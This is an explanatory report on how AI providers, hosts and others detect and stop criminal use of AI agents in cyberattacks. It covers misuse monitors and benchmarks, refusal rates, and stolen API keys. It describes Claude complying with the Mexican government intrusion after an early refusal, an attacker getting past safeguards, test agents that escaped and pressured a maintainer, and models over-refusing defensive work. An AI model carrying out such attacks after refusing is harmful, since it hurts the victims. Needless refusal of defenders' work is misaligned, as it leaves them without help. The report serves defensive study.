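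They compared this with judging each session separately, and with picking out the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions. The test set was balanced, and the published percentages fit 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases:

| Method | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 |

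Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions. Magnet detected only five more attacks than the simpler cross-session method, although it held up better when Isak and Dressman flooded the history with repeated messages.

About 95% of Magnet's alarms were correct, but half the test cases were attacks. Magnet raised false alarms in six of the 168 harmless cases, a rate of 3.6%, which would mean about 360,000 false alarms among 10 million harmless users. The real rate should be lower, because the harmless test cases included failed attacks, which look more suspicious than ordinary conversations. Six errors are also too few for a precise estimate.

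The test covered only phishing and incendiary devices. Magnet can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts. It also connects activity only within a single user ID, though Isak and Dressman suggest that future versions could connect it through payment details, devices or internet addresses.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching a large store of earlier requests for ones that seem to serve the same purpose as a new request, then judging the new request alongside them. It presents this search as only part of a defence. Methods that look back across sessions also require the provider to keep records. Mishcon de Reya reports that Anthropic now requires 30 days of data retention for queries to Fable so that it can detect misuse.

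An alarm also has to come before the theft to prevent it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested both whether and when monitors raise the alarm. Their set of about 6,200 simulated agent conversations includes harmful tasks split into three to 13 smaller requests. For each attack, they marked a window from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the goal. A monitor got credit for timing only if its first alarm fell inside the window.

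Most monitors caught 78–96% of the split-up attacks while wrongly flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations. But the first alarm came within the correct time window in only 14–50% of attacks. The best-timed monitor used one model to quote suspicious passages and another to score them. It caught 93% of the attacks and raised its first alarm at the right time in half of them.

Nearly all the badly timed alarms came early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. An early alarm is a serious problem if it automatically shuts down a customer's agent, since the work may be innocent. It is much less of a problem if it only makes the provider watch more closely, and in a three-hour break-in, an early alarm may be the only useful kind.

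Monitors also flagged attacks that never happened. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the conversations in which the agent refused at the point where the harm would have begun. Even monitors told to judge the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of these on most models. A provider might still want to know about a customer who asked for an attack, but an investigator would waste time looking for a victim.

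The benchmark is easier than real monitoring in some ways. Its split-up attacks involve at most 13 harmful requests, whereas the agents in the Artex cryptocurrency campaign exchanged about 400,000 messages. The permitted false-alarm rate of 10% would mean a million false alarms in 10 million sessions. The timing results are also rather uncertain, because language models labelled where the harm began. A second model labelled 40 of the conversations and marked exactly the same point in 67.5% of them.

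### The 832 banned accounts

The largest public set of real cases comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators found them. These are only some of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail to compare their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

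Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

Most of the users wanted help preparing for attacks. About two-thirds used Claude to write malicious software, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and this technique was the strongest predictor of high risk. But the scoring seems to give such activity extra weight, which may explain part of this result.

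Several traditional warning signs turned out to be weak. Neither the number of techniques an account used nor the user's technical skill had much to do with the account's risk score. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Using an agent didn't distinguish an account either, since 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

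GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, though it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the software around the model, which let Claude connect the stages of an attack and decide what to do next.

Anthropic has therefore begun developing signals for multi-step autonomous activity, which MITRE ATT&CK doesn't yet cover. Agents doing legitimate work also take many steps and choose the next one themselves, so these signals will probably be most useful when combined with evidence of what the agent is doing, such as copying passwords from one machine after another.

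The study describes the criminals Anthropic caught and understood well. It can't show how many Anthropic missed or how many innocent customers its detectors flagged.

### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 are harder to compare because they are largely about other kinds of misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, presents case studies of scams, the targeting of individuals and covert influence operations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that shows how much a provider's records can reveal. The operators asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which exposed their security concerns, and to write code for logging in to social media accounts automatically.

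Google has published findings about other people's attacks, including its May and November descriptions of two groups of agent users. Kramár and colleagues' error rates are more informative about Google's own monitoring, but they come from test prompts, so they don't measure how often or how soon Google catches a customer running a real campaign.

### Are providers fast enough?

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes campaigns that lasted weeks. A politically motivated hacker ran agents on stolen keys for a month and got into at least 14 of 42 target organisations. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks.

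The individual attacks were much faster. One of the affiliates' break-ins went from a stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Three weeks is long enough for 168 break-ins of that length, one after another. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking extortionist, attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

These figures give the length of each campaign but don't show how long Anthropic took to notice it. The report doesn't say when Anthropic's systems first flagged the campaigns, and a campaign that relies on a stolen key can also end because the key's owner cancels it. Anthropic says it detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, but doesn't say when that campaign began. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

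For a rough comparison, OpenAI took more than a week in July 2026 to find evidence that its own test agents had escaped. Monitoring millions of customers' sessions is harder, though a provider may also have systems designed for it.

Providers have more time to stop influence operations than intrusions. Anthropic says it sometimes stopped influence operations during preparation, before they had found an audience. An intrusion may do its damage within hours of the first request, so only the automated layers are likely to be quick enough. By June 2026, Anthropic had added safeguards to its most capable models that immediately block prohibited requests, including those for ransomware development and bulk data theft.

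Slower detection can still protect later victims. Suppose the hacker whose agents attacked 1,200 websites had used a single provider and spread the attempts evenly over 21 days. If the provider had stopped him after three days, the agents would have breached about 14 companies instead of 100. The provider could also have warned those 14, as Anthropic did with organisations affected by GTG-1002, and some of them might not have known about the breach.

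## Will the model itself refuse?

A model can refuse to take part in an attack, but a persistent operator may get past the refusal. In December 2025 someone began using Claude to break into Mexican government agencies. Claude objected early on, but within about 40 minutes the attacker had it helping. Newer models refuse more reliably, and Anthropic now reserves its models' strongest hacking abilities for approved customers. Both measures also hinder professionals who protect networks.

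### Refusals, blocks and access limits

If the operator asks a model to encrypt the furniture wholesaler's forty machines, the model may refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down harmful requests. But the refusal depends on how the model interprets the conversation, and the operator can reply and try again.

A classifier may block the request even if the model would have complied. Because the classifier is a separate system, the provider can make it stricter or more lenient without retraining the model.

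The provider may also block a criminal from using the model. An access limit depends on who the customer is, so it can work even when nothing in his requests looks suspicious. It fails if he has stolen an approved customer's key.

Anthropic combines all three for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The classifiers block ransomware development, but also penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a network), which professionals do every day. They allow defensive work such as fixing known flaws and analysing logs. Anthropic considers some other work, such as scanning public systems, fairly low-risk but still often blocks it as a "safety margin".

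### Why a long task makes refusal harder

Someone who asks a chatbot to write ransomware states the purpose in the request. An agent halfway through an attack has a long record of commands and results, in which the purpose may appear once near the top or not at all. The next step may be to list files, reset a password or copy a database, which system administrators do routinely, or to encrypt a disk, which is normal security practice.

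Knowing the purpose may not be enough either. Anthropic says a lawful break-in differs from a harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and neither the model nor its provider can check a claim of permission.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

In February 2026, the Israeli security start-up Gambit Security found the attacker's conversations with Claude on the open internet. The company's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026) counts nine institutions breached within a month, including the federal tax authority. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds the national electoral institute, several state governments and Mexico City's civil registry.

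The attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data. According to Gambit, it included 195 million tax records, 15.5 million vehicle registrations and 3.6 million property-owner records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the tax records must include companies, duplicates or people who have died.

Claude refused early on, when the attacker wanted it to delete logs and command history during the attack on the tax authority. "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags," it replied. The attacker got around the refusal, and Claude then ran commands on government networks. It still refused some later requests, an Anthropic representative told Bloomberg, but those refusals didn't end the campaign.

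In fuller findings released in April, Gambit counted 1,088 human instructions and 5,317 commands carried out by AI over 34 sessions, or about 32 instructions per session and five commands per instruction. The attacker therefore directed the AI throughout, unlike the operator of the Artex cryptocurrency campaign, who set the goals and left. According to Gambit, the attacker also asked Claude where else he could find government identities, so some of the agencies may have been attacked only because Claude suggested them.

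When Claude ran into problems, the attacker turned to ChatGPT. Gambit says ChatGPT advised him on how to move through networks and how likely he was to be detected, but OpenAI says its tools refused to help. Dragos, which examined more than 350 files from the campaign, found that OpenAI's models processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. Gambit and OpenAI could both be partly right. A model might refuse to plan a break-in but agree to summarise a table of stolen data, because the table doesn't show that the data was stolen.

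Some of the agencies dispute the breach. Jalisco's state government denied it, the electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the tax authority found no evidence of a breach in its access logs. The logs are weak evidence because the attacker had asked Claude to delete logs. Gambit's evidence of an intrusion seems stronger, though it doesn't independently confirm every figure for the stolen data.

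The early refusal doesn't seem to have led anyone to stop the attacker. Anthropic banned his accounts after investigating what Gambit had found. A refusal could prompt the provider to look more closely at an account, but lawful testers get refusals too, so a refusal alone can't justify a ban.

This case also can't show how often refusals work. Someone who gives up after a first refusal commits no crime worth reporting, so public reports are mostly about attackers who kept trying.

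### How often do agents refuse?

Many tests of refusal build on AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark. Its public test set has 176 samples based on 44 tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation. The agent uses simulated tools, so the tests harm no one. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added random text around the tasks and found that refusals became unstable when this made the input much longer.

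*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusals after a single exchange with refusals over a whole AgentHarm task. Agents that didn't refuse generally succeeded in doing the harmful task, so a missing refusal matters more than it would if they usually failed.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed recent figures. It tested 13 models with simulated workplace tools and a set of rules, while an AI model played the user. In the hostile versions, this simulated user adapted each message to the agent's last reply. For example, it might start by asking for a summary of a sales report and end by asking the agent to send customer records outside the company. The benchmark has 35 scenarios and more than 2,500 conversations, which last 14.7 turns on average, counting one user message and everything the agent does in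 response as a turn.

This table shows six of the models. The middle columns give the share of hostile conversations in which the agent had done something prohibited by that point.

| Model | After 1 turn | After 4 turns | After 8 turns | Full conversation | Wrongly refused permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 17% |
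| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 5% | 8% | 12% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% | 33% |

A single-turn test would have missed most of the failures. The models also differ greatly, and those that refuse most aren't necessarily the safest. Mistral Large 3 did the most harm and also refused the most legitimate work.

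Some agents refused at first but later complied, as Claude did in Mexico. Asif and colleagues found that this was rare in the strongest models and much more common in weaker ones.

Trying again also helps an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of test set-ups on a single attempt, and at least once in five attempts in 8%. If the attempts had been independent, the five-attempt figure would have been about 14%. The lower figure suggests that Sol's failures are concentrated in certain situations, so an attacker gains little by repeating a request that Sol handles well.

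Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and handing customer records to an outsider is very different from running an extortion campaign. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate smartphones, used tasks closer to ordinary crime. Several open-source agents never refused a harmful task, and Qwen3.5-Plus, a larger model, refused only 2.2% of them at the first step. Commercial agents sometimes recognised open threats and personal attacks, but most of them rarely reacted when an ordinary-looking action hid the harm. Most steps in a network intrusion also look ordinary.

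In the phone study, agents refused more often over a whole task than at its first step, so the extra steps seem to have helped, probably by giving the agents more chances to notice what they were doing. But in BLINDSPOT, longer conversations brought more failures, probably because a hostile user who keeps replying has more chances to change the agent's behaviour.

The Mexican attacker was at his keyboard when Claude refused and could respond at once. But if an operator is asleep when his agent refuses, the attack may stop until he wakes up, unless he has arranged for another model to take over. Full delegation could therefore make a refusal more effective, though none of these benchmarks tested an agent whose operator was absent.

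Recent models are better at refusing malicious coding requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses them in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more legitimate requests.

Classifiers can add a lot to a model's own refusals. SC Media describes an Anthropic test in which an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get help with a hacking task and could go back and retry whenever it was blocked. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 with its safeguards and 56.6% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Anthropic says most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote machine. It also says it had not yet seen anyone get past the safeguards on more complex and realistic tasks.

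### Who may use the most capable models

Since June 2026 Anthropic has offered its most capable model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was at first available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced November's upgrades, describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

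Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that business customers can also get narrower access to Mythos without joining the verification programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. This gives them much of the defensive benefit without an unrestricted hacking agent.

When Fable 5.2 blocks a cyber request, the customer gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but Anthropic's automated attacker got past the model more than half the time. The block therefore keeps the strongest model out of the attack, but the attacker may still get help from Opus 4.8.

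How much this protects victims depends on the gap between the models. In an Anthropic test on 1,829 published security flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, 81.3%. The gap may be wider for obscure flaws. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. But many criminals don't need obscure flaws. JADEPUFFER's agent attacked neglected machines with known techniques, and Dragos says the Mexican attacker also relied on familiar weaknesses. Keeping Mythos from these attackers would probably have made little difference.

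In September 2026 Anthropic reported that only one of its misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos-class models. That case was illicit distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers without permission. In the other cases, the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. This is encouraging, and Anthropic says its safeguards greatly reduce what Fable and Mythos can do for an attacker, but there are other explanations for the pattern.

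The simplest explanation is that criminals had little time to use the new models. Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Then someone found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and the United States imposed export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned around 1 July with a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The public therefore had Fable for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and only a small group of organisations had Mythos. The older models were also good enough for several large campaigns, so attackers had little reason to switch. Finally, Anthropic can report only the misuse it found, and it might have found a campaign that began in August too late for a September report.

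The statement is good evidence that Fable didn't immediately become criminals' favourite tool, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards would hold against a skilled attacker with a year to work on them.

### What refusals cost defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often language models turned down defensive work:

- 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it more difficult to attack
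- 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software
- 22.7% of requests to assess vulnerabilities

Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 2.72 times as often as neutral ones, even when the task was defensive. The study argues that these refusals mainly burden defenders, because attackers can choose tools that don't refuse.

Saying that the work was authorised made refusals more common. This can be a reasonable response to a claim nobody can check, if criminals make it more often than honest people do. Suppose 990 professional testers and ten criminals ask for help breaking into a network, and half the testers and all the criminals say they have permission. Of the 505 people who claim permission, about 2% are criminals, compared with 1% of everyone who asked. The claim roughly doubles the chance that the person is a criminal, but refusing everyone who makes it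 would turn away 495 honest people to stop ten criminals.

Better classifiers can block fewer legitimate requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If the requests were similar and Anthropic is right about the safeguards, most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic also intends its classifiers to allow defensive configuration and malware analysis, which *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that models often refuse.

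Verified access solves this more directly, because the provider checks the customer instead of relying on a claim in a message. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced plans in August 2026 to expand its verification programme, along with a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. The expansion should help a security company that tests networks, but it will probably do less for the one person who looks after the computers at a small charity and doesn't think of himself as a cybersecurity professional.

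Verification also can't guarantee that an approved tester behaves lawfully. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had broken into and extorted. If his claim is true, he had a genuine record as a security researcher. A stolen key to Mythos would also be worth more to criminals than the ordinary keys they already use.

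### Could stopping midway do damage?

An agent that refuses halfway through an attack could leave its victim with damage that nobody can undo. Suppose the agent is encrypting the wholesaler's forty machines one at a time and plans to save the key when it finishes. After twelve machines, it concludes that this is extortion and stops. The other twenty-eight machines are safe, but the key to the first twelve is lost, so even paying a ransom wouldn't unlock them. If the agent had saved the key first, stopping would have done no extra harm. No benchmark seems to measure this kind of damage.

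Stopping during a theft is less risky because less data usually leaves the network. But the attacker keeps any passwords the agent has already sent him and may be able to continue by hand or with another model.

A mistaken refusal can also do damage. If a classifier stops a hospital's agent after it has removed a firewall's old rules but before it has added the new ones, the network may be left open. Passing the request to another model, as Fable does, could reduce this risk if the second model can finish the job.

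The safest time to refuse is before the agent has changed anything. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier than previous models, for instance by asking what something is for before starting work. Asking early won't help when the purpose becomes clear only later. An agent that has already locked twelve machines could try to unlock them before it stops, but it would be making further changes to a stranger's network on its own judgement. If it had misunderstood the situation, it could do more damage than by stopping immediately.

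## What is left when no provider is watching?

An attacker can evade a provider by stealing a customer's access to a model, so that the provider sees the requests but attributes them to the customer. He can also run an open-weight model on his own machine or a hijacked one, where its developer can't see what he does with it. Hosting companies, the owners of stolen keys and the victims can still stop some of these attacks, but most of them notice an attack later than a provider could.

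### Stolen keys and who pays for them

A company that builds software on a model gets an API key, a string of characters that the provider uses to identify the company's programs and bill for their use. Anthropic writes that a stolen key gives the thief "loot", "compute" and "cover". He can sell the key, run his agents at the owner's expense, and leave a trail that leads to the owner.

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking extortionist, previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies. He then broke into an AI vendor's testing system and stole the vendor's keys to several providers' models. His operation automatically switched to those keys, at the vendor's expense, and continued attacking the vendor.

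The attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days came from the same servers. The attacker had found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes. He tried more than a dozen times to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and failed each time. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the companies he got into.

Many thieves sell access instead of using it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes resellers who pool keys and offer the models at a fraction of the normal price. It has seen exposed keys enter such a pool within minutes. Many buyers are just developers looking for a bargain. But pooling may mix requests from hundreds of strangers on one key and spread an attacker's requests over many keys, which undermines any detection method that combines evidence from a single user's sessions.

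The buyers can be victims too. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold what it said was cheap access to Claude but gave buyers a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers cases that Google's investigators handled. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Total costs reached $1 million in the worst cases, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). Several victims were billed for AI services they had never switched on, because thieves had got into their cloud accounts and activated the services.

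In one case, a reseller ran up almost $1 million on a victim's account while charging customers about $60 a month for unlimited use. The reseller would have needed more than 16,000 monthly payments to take in that much.

At about $4 per attempted break-in, $100,000 of stolen access would pay for 25,000 attempts. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat team, warns of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". But if most people using stolen access are only looking for cheap access, a victim's bill is a poor measure of how much crime it paid for.

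When someone uses a stolen key, the provider's classifiers still score the requests, and the provider can cancel the key and warn its owner. But it can't easily ban the thief, who moves on to another key.

### An agent looking for unguarded models

Some companies run models on their own servers and accidentally leave them open to the internet. In summer 2026 the security firm Symantec set up a decoy that looked like one of these servers. An attacker's software connected to it and sent a full set of instructions intended for a working model.

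*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The model was supposed to find targets, steal passwords and databases, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. This is clear evidence that an operator intended full delegation, which most of the other cases lack. But the 100,000 figure was a limit, not a count of actions taken, and the decoy never ran the attacker's tools, so the report doesn't show that the agent worked.

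The software also looked for gateways to companies' paid AI accounts, but a provider would still see requests sent through those. If the software hijacked an open-weight model on a company's own server, only that company could notice, perhaps because its other programs slowed down.

Many people are looking for machines running exposed AI models. Markovic's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them attempts to find models, try stolen keys or locate exposed settings. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that another research team's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

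### The campaign that counted 647,017 systems

A provider may be able to see a criminal's requests even when he uses an open-weight model. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models for download and also sells access to them. In May 2026 a Chinese-speaking hacker used the paid service to power Hermes, the agent program also found in the Thai finance ministry's network, so DeepSeek could have seen his requests.

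In a case Unit 42 published at the end of July, a hacker sent an agent a task through Telegram. Unit 42 recovered no further instructions from that session. The agent tried and failed to break into one kind of software, then concluded that too few copies were vulnerable to justify continuing. It compared ten product families and picked a more popular program, with 647,017 copies visible on the internet.

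The agent attacked very few of the roughly 25,000 copies of the software in China. It sampled about 100, contacted about 40 and found three running a vulnerable version. Every break-in attempt failed because of how the owners had set up the software, and a scan of about fifty more copies found nothing to attack. Since the agent didn't break into any of them, Unit 42 seems generous in crediting it with doing hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes.

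The hacker had more success with manual attacks, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. He tried more than 460 targets across his manual and automated attacks.

The agent also exposed him. In response to one of his messages, it made his entire home folder public, including his keys, target lists and session logs.

OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and the company had already disabled an account it believes was connected to the campaign when Unit 42 contacted it. Unit 42 describes no similar action by DeepSeek, and thinks the hacker settled on DeepSeek's model because it had few safety controls. If a provider can monitor how its model is used but doesn't intervene, victims are no better protected than if the hacker had run the model on their own computer.

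### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are about half a year behind the best closed ones at hacking. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. In May, Epoch AI had estimated a four-month gap in general capability. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten. These ranges overlap, so it isn't clear whether the gap is still shrinking.

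AISI sees the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the closed models to prepare. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. If the gap is six or seven months, open-weight models would reach that level around October or November.

NIST (2026), the American standards agency, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven out of ten. NIST concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. However, the simulation had no defenders, and its designers had ensured that the attack could be completed.

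A criminal who runs his own model can make up for a success rate as low as one in ten by trying repeatedly, with no risk of a ban. If the true rate is 10% and attempts are independent, there is a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. But one success in ten trials is too little data to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.

The largest open-weight models need expensive machines. If a criminal rents these machines, the hosting company can cut him off. He can avoid that by running a smaller, less capable model at home. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

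### Who else can act?

The speeds in this table are rough judgements.

| Who can act | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and hosting companies | Attack traffic leaving a server, complaints from targets | Minutes to switch off a server, but often hours or days to decide |
| Payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | Links between an account or wallet and a known crime | Usually after someone has paid |
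| Owners of AI keys | Unusual spending | At once with a working limit, otherwise when the bill arrives |
| Operators of decoys | The attacker's own requests | Seconds to record them, often months to publish |
| Software makers and users | A known flaw | Days to months |
| Police | Logs, seized servers, payment records | Months or years |
| Websites that check agents' identities | A registered identifier | At once, if the agent has one |

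Hosting companies have the most direct control, because switching off a server stops any agent running on it, whichever model it uses. But ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes criminals who took over an organisation's cloud systems, ran a team of agents from them and finished a mass attack in six hours. A complaint left in a support queue overnight would have come too late. Checking customers' identities wouldn't have helped either, because the host's customer was itself a victim. Some hosts also make a business of ignoring complaints.

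Exchanges can freeze stolen money when a criminal tries to turn cryptocurrency into cash, but nobody can freeze a Bitcoin wallet. Tracing a payment can also mislead investigators, and in the JADEPUFFER case it would probably have led them to a stranger. Payment companies may have more influence over the resale of AI access. A reseller that charges $60 a month depends on many small payments from ordinary buyers, and would lose some of those buyers if it could no longer take cards.

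A spending limit costs little and can prevent a very large bill. IBM's *LLMjacking* describes a startup whose bill went from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days. A $500 limit would have prevented nearly all of that loss if it had held. IBM says that thieves have exceeded usage caps in some cases, and Unit 42 warns that a thief who steals an administrator's account can remove the caps.

Spending limits protect the key's owner better than they protect anyone else. At $4 per attempt, $500 still pays for 125 attempted break-ins, which would produce about ten breaches at the success rate of the hacker who attacked 1,200 websites. A company that normally spends $50,000 a month might not notice the extra $500.

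Decoys have become more useful as agents have become more common. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy that used planted instructions and response times to tell agents from other attackers. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and only eight possible AI agents. Symantec's decoy later captured an agent's complete instructions in the summer, but Symantec did not publish them until 21 October. Sharing the attacker's addresses privately could help other targets sooner, until he changes them.

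Patching known flaws works against every attacker, whichever model they use. Hultquist says most attackers are still going after "known, unfixed issues", only faster. Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine. IBM reports that CISA is considering a shorter patching deadline for federal agencies.

Installing updates promptly isn't always enough. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received them in an update. Only the browser's developers could have closed that gap, by shipping updates sooner after publishing the fixes.

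Only the police can arrest the operator, but they first have to identify him, and he has to be somewhere that will arrest or extradite him. One of the few known actions against stolen AI access came from a company, when Microsoft sued a group that used stolen keys to its AI services. GBHackers (2025) reports that Microsoft dismantled the operation.

### Could a website trace an agent to its owner?

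Several proposals would give AI agents something like a number plate. The owner registers the agent, the agent signs its requests with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone it harms can ask the registry whom to contact. Companies already sell versions for their customers' own agents. Unit 42's parent company, for example, offers a registry of agents whose identities other systems can verify.

Agent identifiers would help most when a lawful operator's agent misbehaves. When AISI's test agents pressured a software maintainer under invented names in July 2026, an identifier could have helped him find out whom to call. A criminal would not register his agent. If websites refused unidentified agents, he could steal a registered identity, as criminals already steal keys, or make his agent look like a person using a browser. Tracing schemes could also help catch an agent its operator no longer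 controls, but only if the operator registered it before losing control.

### What the law asks of providers

No major law makes a provider responsible for spotting every extortionist among its customers. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty of care by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. A voluntary code on how to comply lists large-scale cyberattacks among the risks to assess.

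The Act exempts open-weight developers from some paperwork, but these duties still apply if their models are capable enough. The duties are hard to enforce when the developer is outside Europe and thousands of people already have copies of the model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model carries out a cyberattack, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI-run attack on the scale of NotPetya might qualify, but JADEPUFFER's encryption of 1,342 records falls far below that threshold.

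The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models. It reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

### Do providers still have the most leverage?

The main argument for concentrating on providers is that they can refuse a request before any harm is done. A hosting company usually learns of an attack after it has started, and the police usually learn of it after it is over. One improvement to a provider's safeguards also protects every potential victim at once.

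Criminals' behaviour offers some evidence that they prefer closed models to open-weight ones. GTG-50020 tried hard to reach an unreleased Claude model, and thieves keep stealing keys to closed models although open-weight ones are free to download. The thefts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a stolen key, unlike a downloaded model, comes with the use of somebody else's computers. Some thieves may want that computing power as much as the better model.

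Providers can do less to stop attacks on easy targets like JADEPUFFER's once an open-weight model is good enough to carry them out. Closed models are about six months ahead of open-weight ones, and that lead matters more for a well-defended company, provided the company uses the time to find and fix its own flaws.

The developer of an open-weight model can do the most to prevent misuse before release, when it can still test the model and decide to keep it private. After release, AISI warns, the risk of misuse is "persistent and irreversible". Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, stresses the benefits of openness, since his company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test agents attacked it in July. He argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in The Next Web's article calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew can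 change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. Most small organisations also lack engineers who can put a model to use during an attack, as Hugging Face's did.
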